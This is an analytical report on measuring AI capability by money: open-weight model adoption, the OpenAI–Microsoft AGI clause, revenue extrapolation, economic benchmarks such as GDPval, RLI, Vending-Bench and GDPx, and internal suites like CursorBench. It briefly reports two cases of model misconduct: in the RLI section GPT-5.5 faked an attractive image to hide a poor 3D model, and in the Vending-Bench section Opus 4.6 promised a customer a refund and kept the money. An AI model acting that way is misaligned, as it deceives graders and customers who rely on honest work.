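An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. By the end of 2025 the best of these were Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp all scored about 145 on the ECI, nine points below Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April 2025, so the open-weight models were close to the level the best closed models had reached some months earlier.

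On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use such models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that the models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They attributed the demand to low cost, freedom to customise, and performance near that of the leading systems. The chairmen had a reason to stress how far the models had spread, because they regard the Chinese models as a security risk and want the United States to develop a competitor. But their examples rest on information from the companies themselves.

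IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and they summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company deployed 25 model families with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months.

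Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The price in the revenue formula is therefore zero, so even 80,000 exchanges a day add nothing to Alibaba's revenue from Airbnb. Airbnb and DoorDash instead pay whoever supplies the computers. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names a third example, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. When such a company sells a product built on a free model, the customer's payment counts as the product maker's revenue, not the model developer's.

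These cases do not show that the Chinese models are as capable as the best closed ones. Adoption shows that a model is good enough for a job, such as summarising support calls, and a model that is far better than the job requires may win no extra business. Competition from such models can also hold down the revenue of stronger ones. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a price war with Chinese competitors.

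### What market share and token share miss

Counting tokens works even when a model is free, because the model still has to process text. But token counts can be a poor guide to value. Epoch AI's revenue study cites a claim by Doubao, the AI business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, that it was generating 4 trillion tokens a day. At the company's listed prices, those tokens would bring in at most $220 million a year, or about 15 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI thinks the actual revenue was lower, because most of the tokens probably came from a free app.

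A model's shares of tasks, tokens and spending can differ widely, even within one firm. Suppose a firm sends 80 easy tasks to a free model and 20 hard ones to a paid model, which reasons at length and uses ten times as many tokens per task. The paid model does 20% of the tasks, processes 71% of the tokens and accounts for all the spending on models. All of these figures are accurate, but none of them measures whether the free model could have done the hard tasks.

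The available data also cover only part of the market. To estimate DeepSeek's sales in the first half of 2025, Epoch AI looked at web traffic and data from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many companies' models. These data suggested revenue similar to Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. But OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through it. If Airbnb runs an Alibaba model on its own servers, that use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data or Alibaba's sales. It doesn't appear in Alibaba's web traffic either, because guests visit Airbnb's website.

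Market share data are most useful for following one group of customers over time. If programmers who can easily switch keep moving hard tasks to a more expensive model, they probably find it better. Overall market share also reflects free apps, old contracts and companies that chose the cheapest model that worked.

### Artificial general intelligence as $100 billion in profit

Some people have used money to measure AI far more advanced than today's. The best-known case is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license to Microsoft some of its technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's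 board decided that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the new technology.

The charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. It doesn't list the work it covers or specify how many jobs count as "most". In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

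The number came from the investors' terms, not from a theory of intelligence. If they had negotiated half as much, the same AI system would have counted as AGI at half the profit. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's part of the total was $92 billion at the time. The same $92 billion figure came up in court in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 listed it as the target return on investments of about $13 billion.

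Accounts of the test differ on whether the systems must actually earn the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the systems need to generate about $100 billion, which would mean waiting for the profits. The wording Willison quotes requires only the ability to generate them, and The Decoder's other article also says actual profits were unnecessary. OpenAI's board would decide whether its AI could produce the money, using a method Microsoft had to approve.

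Both versions are poor measures of capability. A company can earn $100 billion from phones or advertising with no general AI at all. If several companies built AGI at about the same time, competition could push prices close to the cost of computing and leave little profit. OpenAI's quarterly operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although its models were improving. A test that required only the ability to earn the money would not be affected by such losses, but it would replace an accounting figure with a forecast. Outsiders could not check that forecast in a company's accounts, so the test would lose the main attraction of a financial measure.

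Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preferred a different economic test, 10% annual growth in world output. This test would count benefits to AI's customers as well as profits to its makers, and no company could meet it by taking business from a rival. But growth would probably lag the technology, since factories, laws and habits take time to change.

The companies have since removed the link between AGI and their payments. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI arrived. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models would last until 2032 regardless. Microsoft did not give a definition for the panel to apply in the announcement. In a joint statement in February 2026, the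 companies said only that the definition in the contract had not changed.

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The two companies evidently found a fixed date easier to work with than an expert judgement or a profit target.

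### Extending the revenue curve to world output

The other financial yardstick is to extend AI revenue along its current trend until it rivals the output of the whole world economy. The idea is that a system able to do most paid work should be able to earn an amount comparable to what people now earn from that work. The calculation takes one line:

years = ln(world output ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

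You and Bye's estimate of almost $10 billion a month in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 is about $120 billion a year. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, about 920 times as much. The table shows when revenue would equal world output at different growth rates, assuming that world output stays the same.

| Yearly growth factor | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date |
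|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Combined revenue, early 2026 | 3.3 | Late 2029 |
| 4.7 | Combined revenue, 2025 | 4.4 | Early 2031 |
| 3.2 | Combined revenue, 2024 | 5.9 | Mid-2032 |
| 1.9 | OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | 10.6 | Early 2037 |
| 1.3 | Typical large company's climb from $10 billion to $100 billion | 26 | About 2052 |

Supporters of this method say that revenue is harder to game than benchmark scores and, unlike them, has a natural endpoint. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the method some weight, but less than it gives its own detailed model of AI progress. One of its members has said that the simple extrapolation gives a date in the early 2030s, which agrees with the middle of the table.

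The group's main objection is that the extrapolation assumes revenue will keep multiplying by the same factor each year. Most start-ups slow down a lot after an initial burst, so a forecaster should expect AI companies to slow down too. But a forecaster cannot simply use the growth rates of past companies, because none of them ever grew to match the world economy, and so their record implies that AGI will never arrive. Choosing a rate between constant growth and that record requires a view about how capable AI will become, which is what the extrapolation was supposed to provide.

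Burnham's research for Epoch AI in 2025 supports the expectation of a slowdown. He found seven US companies in the past fifty years that grew from about $10 billion in yearly revenue to $100 billion in less than a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance took five years. Gilead Sciences, with a new hepatitis drug, and Cheniere Energy, with a spike in gas prices, each more than doubled their revenue from a base above $10 billion, but then levelled off and declined. Burnham relied largely on chatbots to find his examples and checked some by hand, so he may have missed a few. Even OpenAI projected that its growth would slow from 2.3 times in 2026 to 1.6 times in 2028.

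Anthropic has already broken this pattern in one respect, as its run rate rose from $9 billion to $80 billion in ten months by Sacra's estimates. A run rate is not a full year of sales, but a forecaster relying on Burnham's list would have thought such a rise very unlikely. Unlike most businesses, AI companies can release a much better product several times a year. The AI Futures forecasters argue that continued fast growth at a very large size, such as revenue still more than doubling each year at around $100 billion, would be evidence of escalating usefulness. Anthropic is now close to that size, and its latest run-rate growth, about 2.3 times a year, is only just fast enough to meet that standard.

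AGI could exist for some time while a shortage of chips kept revenue well below the level meant to mark its arrival. Todd estimates that the world has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 100 million human workers with GPT-5's abilities. If the same chips could run fully human-level workers, and customers paid $50 an hour for each, a typical American white-collar wage, 2,000 hours a year would bring in $10 trillion, less than a tenth of world output. Running the workers day and night would bring in about $44 trillion. Competition could keep revenue lower still.

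An error in the revenue level assumed to mark AGI matters less when revenue grows fast. If AGI arrived when revenue was a tenth of world output rather than all of it, the forecast date would be about a year and a half earlier if revenue multiplied by 4.7 each year, but almost nine years earlier if it multiplied by 1.3. The growth rate is the bigger source of uncertainty, and Anthropic's yearly growth factor fell from 36 to 4.6 in a single quarter.

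The forecast also depends on which company's revenue is used. The AI Futures forecasters point out that extending OpenAI's revenue gives a different date from extending that of Nvidia, which sells the chips. The combined revenue of several AI developers is a better choice than one company's, because customers who move from OpenAI to Anthropic leave the total unchanged. But adding Nvidia's sales would count some money twice, because developers use revenue from their customers to pay for chips, directly or through cloud providers.

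Delay is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a warning. Revenue comes after a company has released a model and customers have found uses for it. Mythos, for example, was not yet fully on sale when Todd wrote. AI that helps its developer design the next model earns nothing directly, however capable it is. Todd's main concern is a feedback loop in which such AI speeds up AI research. The early stages would take place inside the developer, while its sales could continue on their old trend.

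## Can a test be built from paid work?

An economic benchmark is a test that is built from paid work, scored in money, or scored against paid professionals. It reflects market value sooner than revenue does, because a tester can run it on the day a model comes out. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for OpenAI's version.

### Professional tasks judged against an expert's work

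OpenAI used national statistics to choose the occupations covered by GDPval. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector it chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of their work was digital. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them.

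Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe a typical GDPval task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. The model receives the client's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns an Excel file. The average GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours.

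Another expert in the same occupation grades the results by ranking unlabelled pieces of work, one of which came from a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour. In the main experiment, each model attempted the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the human's.

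The grading was not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a small gap between two models could depend on who did the grading.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original 2025 results, with 47.6% wins and ties. Its documents and slides looked better than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated more accurately. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. Scores also depend partly on the set-up. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt with detailed instructions for checking its files and made some improvements to its harness. Together, these changes removed the black squares that had spoiled half of the PDFs. The prompt alone raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

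Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a version called GDPval-AA that compares models only with each other. Each model attempts the 220 public tasks once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A panel of judges then picks the better of two models' results (an earlier version used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge). The wins and losses become Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In the standard version:

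expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

The scale gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the November 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. By the standard formula, Opus 5.5 should beat DeepSeek's model in about 82% of comparisons, but Kimi in only 51%. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the top three are effectively tied. Brand and Burnham add that the ratings can't show whether a model matches a professional, because the comparisons include no human work.

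### Freelance jobs with known prices

OpenAI estimates the value of a GDPval task by multiplying the expert's time by the median wage for the occupation, but freelance jobs have real prices. In February 2025 Samuel Miserendino and three colleagues at OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature and were worth $1 million in total.

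In the coding jobs, a model has to write a change that passes tests of the working software, and experienced engineers had checked those tests. In the management jobs, it chooses between competing proposals and succeeds if it picks the same one as the original manager. A model "earns" the price of every job it gets right. The best model when the test launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. Scoring by price gives expensive jobs more weight than a simple count of successes would.

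The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a much wider range of freelance work, including animation, architecture, music and product design. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) developed it at Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied 550 past projects, and that the developers kept 240 after checking them for completeness and quality. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $600. The developers excluded work that required contact with the client.

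Three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. A project passes if a majority says yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The table gives the best results at four dates. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced the July figure, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure from Anthropic's launch material.

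| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In the same November comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 20.8%, a difference of roughly one project.

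Better models account for only part of the rise. The early agents had one hour and at most $30 of computing per project. By July, the testers allowed 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. They also added a second AI agent, which criticised the work until the first agent fixed it or the money ran out. The larger budget may be a fair way to test what a model can do, but $150 is three-quarters of the median project's price.

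Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because nearly all the early projects failed. Two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will become a better test of the grading as more projects pass.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while humans passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a poor 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D model in design software to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. Automated grading can therefore be useful for a ranking like GDPval-AA's,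 even when it badly overstates how much of the work is good enough to sell.

### A simulated business scored by its balance

Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in 2025, has a single long task. A model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The score is the value of the cash and unsold stock at the end, and no one grades the individual decisions.

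Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first Vending-Bench tests, averaging about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. In its worst run it ended with $476, less than it started with. In failed runs, models forgot orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered. A test made of short, separate tasks would reveal few of these errors. In Vending-Bench 2, a later version that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026.

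A bank balance has no maximum, so the test can't saturate in the way that FrontierMath did. But the balance depends on the simulation's rules for customers and suppliers, so earning $8,000 in the simulation doesn't predict earnings from a real machine. A model can also raise its balance through bad conduct. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

### Choosing the work to include

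Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that OpenAI was wrong to select the work in its economic benchmark by share of national output. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from fields where the best models bring a high return, and think many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of such a model.

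SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, with help from 14 specialised data companies. The fields are chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and AI that improves AI. The test deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the launch in early November 2026, with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

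Choosing tasks by national output is better than GDPx for estimating how much of today's paid work AI could do, because it includes occupations that employ many people. GDPx is better at separating the strongest models, and may provide earlier evidence of abilities that a few customers will pay a lot for. But its choice of fields depends on a forecast of which fields will be lucrative. If the forecast is wrong, large improvements on GDPx could bring in little revenue. Kan and colleagues were pleased that the ranking matched their own impressions of the models, but this is weak evidence that the test works because they also chose the fields.

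GDPx has practical limits too. It averages 19 tasks per field, so one or two tasks can change how models rank within a field. At launch, almost every model scored zero in law and finance, where the test gave no credit for partly correct work. Safety filters also lower some scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment by blocking the model's attempts. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three fields, and accept that either ranking could be called correct. A customer who needs help with biology can't use an ability that the filter blocks, but a researcher who wants to know what the model can do should not count the block as a failure.

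Economic benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Fable 5.2 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 5.5 on RLI but scored 36 points lower on GDPval-AA, where their error ranges overlapped. The two benchmarks use different harnesses and judges as well as different tasks, so these results alone can't show whether they measure different abilities.

### Do economic benchmarks measure a separate ability?

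Zhu (2026) examined this statistically in *One Capability or Many?*, using scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 6, 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (each is one model at one effort setting). Four of the benchmarks count as economic: GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (technical work at a command line), τ²-Bench (telecom support) and τ³-Banking (customer service for a financial company). The other eight test abilities such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

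Factor analysis is a method for finding out whether a few hidden abilities could explain many test scores. Suppose that pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in chemistry and history. One general ability could explain this. If physics and chemistry marks still rise and fall together among pupils of equal general ability, a second, scientific factor may be at work. In symbols:

score on a test = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + remainder

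A loading is how strongly a test is linked to a factor. If economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, they should all have high loadings on a factor of their own.

Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more of the variation than random numbers would. The first factor explained 9.53 of the twelve units of variation (one per benchmark), far above the cut-off of 1.79. The second explained 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so a single general factor was enough. It remained the only one after Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, and the economic benchmarks formed no factor of their own. A high GDPval-AA rating is therefore mostly evidence that a model is good at benchmarks in general, and calling a test "economic" does not establish that it measures a separate talent for paid work.

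When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, the four economic benchmarks did group together, but the estimates were imprecise. Zhu treats this grouping as an idea to test on new data.

In the three-factor version, release date alone accounted for about half of the differences between models on the general factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point fall was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its size is very uncertain, with an error range from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Still, comparing an old model with a new one mainly shows that the new one is better, so a buyer learns more by comparing models released at about the same time.

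Zhu's other test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the simple average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% range 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the hidden scores have a variance of one. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks individually, but not for τ²-Bench.

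A single overall score therefore loses some useful information, which is a reason to publish the separate results beside it. But three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more on average, so the lost information is not specifically economic. The advantage of using three factors also appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

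The two findings are compatible. A new factor has to explain a lot of variation to pass the first test, especially with only 96 configurations, while a small gain in accuracy is enough to pass the second. Zhu always kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the study doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict economic ones. The data didn't include RLI, SWE-Lancer, Vending-Bench or GDPx. Zhu also didn't compare any score with an outside result, such as a firm's productivity, so how well economic benchmarks predict such results is still an open question.

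### From a win rate to a share of a job

A model that matches or beats professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks can't do 74% of their jobs. One reason is that somebody has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the effect for an expert who tries the model once, checks the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task alone:

time with AI = model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × time alone

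Here w is the share of results that are good enough, and the paper uses the model's win rate for it. On the public tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to check a result. GPT-5 does the work in about four and a half minutes. The last two rows below apply the same formula to hypothetical models as fast as GPT-5.

| Model | Results good enough | Minutes per task | Speed compared with working alone |
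|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 1.02 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12 times |
| Hypothetical | 74% | 219 | 1.85 times |
| Hypothetical | 100% | 114 | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, but made the expert only 12% faster. With GPT-4o, the expert would have lost time. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if the expert still checked everything. The calculation may underestimate the gain, because people get quicker at checking and can correct a flawed draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the time that companies already spend checking human work.

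It leaves out the cost of serious errors that the check misses. Expert graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. On these figures, trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 per task. If one undetected error per thousand tasks cost $100,000, the average loss would be $100 per task, more than the saving.

The tasks also make up only part of a job. GDPval leaves out work that involves talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or relying on knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose tasks like those in the test take up 16 hours of a 40-hour week. If 74% of the model's results are good enough, the formula gives a new time of about 8.7 hours for those tasks. The employee saves 7.3 hours, or 18% of the week.

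Counting tasks can mislead in another way, because some are worth far more than others. If a test has eight tasks worth $100 each and two worth $1,600 each, a model that succeeds at seven of the small ones and neither of the large ones has completed 70% of the tasks but only 17.5% of the work by value. In the original GDPval results, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours. On RLI, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer.

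A GDPval prompt contains or points to everything the model needs, while an employee often has to work out what the manager wants and where the information is. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, is closer to real office work because it hides the relevant files among unrelated ones. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the best score in February 2026 was 30%. But Brand and Burnham note that in all the tests they compared, the model works from one fixed request and can't ask the client a question. They expect that if models score highly, professionals will delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

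Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work, which requires them to gather the context themselves. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). An article can meet two-thirds of the criteria and still be unusable if it draws the wrong conclusion. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, including the two with the highest ECI scores (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

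## What is in an internal task suite, and what does it add?

Many companies that build or buy AI models test them on their own employees' work, as Epoch AI did, but usually keep the tasks private. Such a suite can match a company's needs more closely than any public benchmark. How much outsiders can learn from the scores depends on where the tasks came from, who graded the results and how the company used the scores.

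### How a company builds a suite

An internal task suite usually starts with a record of employees working with an AI agent. Jain explains that Cursor uses a program called Cursor Blame to trace finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Cursor then uses the request as the task and the finished code as the reference solution.

Most work records are messier than that, because developers change their minds halfway through, ask unrelated questions and spread one job over several conversations. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a program that reads the conversations alongside the history of code changes and groups those that served a single goal. They used it to build an open test of 242 tasks from 61 public code repositories, and a second test from a company's private development logs.

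The company then has to rebuild the environment so that a model starts from the code as it was before the change, with working supporting software. *REAP* (2026) describes a system that does this for an organisation with a monorepo, a single shared repository for its code. Old snapshots of the monorepo gradually stop working, so the system automatically builds new versions of the suite from recent sessions. It uses only conversations with a single request, which are easier to turn into tests, so the suite leaves out jobs that needed discussion.

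Developers' requests are often short and vague, which makes grading difficult. Many different changes can satisfy such a request, and a fixed set of checks may reject good ones, as happened with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. Cursor uses AI agents as graders instead. AI graders can score work too highly, as the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index did, so Cursor also runs experiments with live users. These catch changes that pass the grader but make the product worse to use.

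Scores are comparable only if the harness and effort setting stay the same. Lu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness on their open test, and the best combination solved 39.3% of the tasks at the first attempt. Changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to 8.4 percentage points.

The effort setting can matter even more. On Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.7% at low effort, at an average cost of $1.17 per task, and 57.8% at maximum effort, at $13.43. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 48.4% at maximum effort, at $1.12. Haiku therefore scores higher when both models are limited to a little over a dollar per task, even though Opus scores higher when both use the same effort setting.

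Models can also pass a task once and fail it the next time, so testers repeat each task. The public benchmark Terminal-Bench, for example, drops a task once every model in the latest generation solves it in five out of five runs. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would pass all five only about a third of the time, so the rule removes only tasks that the latest models solve reliably.

Retiring tasks changes scores. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench dropped 8 of its 74 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. A model that had solved 40 of the 74, including those 8, would fall from 54% to 48% without getting any worse. Terminal-Bench therefore requires new runs whenever the task set changes. Version 4.0 came out in August 2026, a month after version 3.0, so a public benchmark can renew its tasks as quickly as a private suite, but a private suite can keep the new ones secret.

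### CursorBench

Cursor's tool runs on other companies' models, so Cursor needs to know which are best at programming. It also needs to test its own model, Composer. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes Cursor's test suite, CursorBench, as a quality-control tool that has moved into product marketing. Model sellers also use it in their marketing. For example, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Claude Fable 5, mentions that Cursor runs every model through the suite.

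Cursor replaces or adds tasks in its internal suite every few months. Version 3.0 covered editing, reorganising and repairing code. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and finding bugs, and version 3.2 added following instructions and advanced use of tools. Version 4.0 added longer jobs, including investigations and work where the model has to infer what the developer wants. This range makes the suite more realistic than public programming tests, which mostly consist of bug fixes.

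The sampling is harder to judge. The tasks come from Cursor's engineers, who build AI tools and may write requests differently from programmers at a bank. Cursor Blame also starts from code that an agent wrote and an engineer kept. If an agent failed and the engineer gave up or wrote the code by hand, Cursor Blame has nothing to trace. Tasks gathered only this way would under-represent the work that existing agents could not do.

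Neither Jain's article nor the leaderboard gives the number of tasks, which readers need to tell a real difference from chance. For a score of about 57%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 5 points with 100 tasks and 1.6 points with 1,000. Opus 5.5 is 2.3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 when both run at maximum effort. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but only Cursor has the information to judge which ones are.

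Scores from different versions of the suite are not directly comparable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on an earlier version, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. On version 4.0, Composer 2.5 scores 27.7%. Most of that drop must come from the change in tasks, since the model's name and version number are the same. The low score is also some evidence that Cursor did not design the new version to favor its own product.

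Outsiders can't correct mistakes in the suite or run it themselves. Version 3.1 of CursorBench improved the grading of some editing tasks, but readers can't tell which earlier scores were wrong. By contrast, anyone can audit SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI did. Epoch AI includes CursorBench in its benchmark collection, but it copies the scores from Cursor's leaderboard instead of running the test. None of the leaderboard's 77 entries is for a GPT-6 model, so a reader who wants to know how GPT-6 Astra would do has to wait for Cursor to test it.

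Jain's evidence that CursorBench matches developers' experience comes from Cursor's measurements of its own users. This is the right evidence for deciding which model to offer in Cursor, but it is weaker evidence of how the models would perform in another company's tool.

### Amazon's test for Ergo

Amazon released the model Ergo in December 2026 and let anyone download its weights. The announcement by Amazon (2026) includes results on FMR-Bench, an internal suite of tasks from across the company's businesses, including retail and chip design. Amazon keeps the tasks' data out of training and calls the tasks "the most objective measure" of how Ergo will perform on customers' problems.

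FMR-Bench has three parts. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon measure the percentage of tasks that a model solves on the first attempt, while Code Quality scores the work against a list of criteria. The table compares the results with those on three public programming benchmarks.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (internal) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (internal) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
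| Code Quality (internal) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |

Ergo looks much weaker than Opus 5.5 in the internal results, especially on long tasks, where it succeeds about a third as often. Ergo scores slightly higher on DeepSWE, so a reader who saw only that result would badly underestimate the gap on Amazon's work. Amazon deserves some credit for publishing results in which a competitor does so much better.

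The pattern is reversed for Moonshot's Kimi, which scores below Ergo on all three internal tests but above it on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the announcement. Moonshot may have trained Kimi more heavily for the kinds of tasks that appear in public tests. Or Amazon may have developed Ergo for work like Amazon's own, which is what its internal suite contains. We can't tell from the scores which of these explanations is right, and both could be.

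Either way, the internal result is useful to Amazon and to customers with similar work, but it is weaker evidence that Ergo is the better programmer in general. Amazon also had a reason to prefer private tests. *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter* reports that in December 2025 the company's head of AI at the time dismissed public benchmarks and called for fully held-out tests, while Amazon's model ranked low on a public leaderboard.

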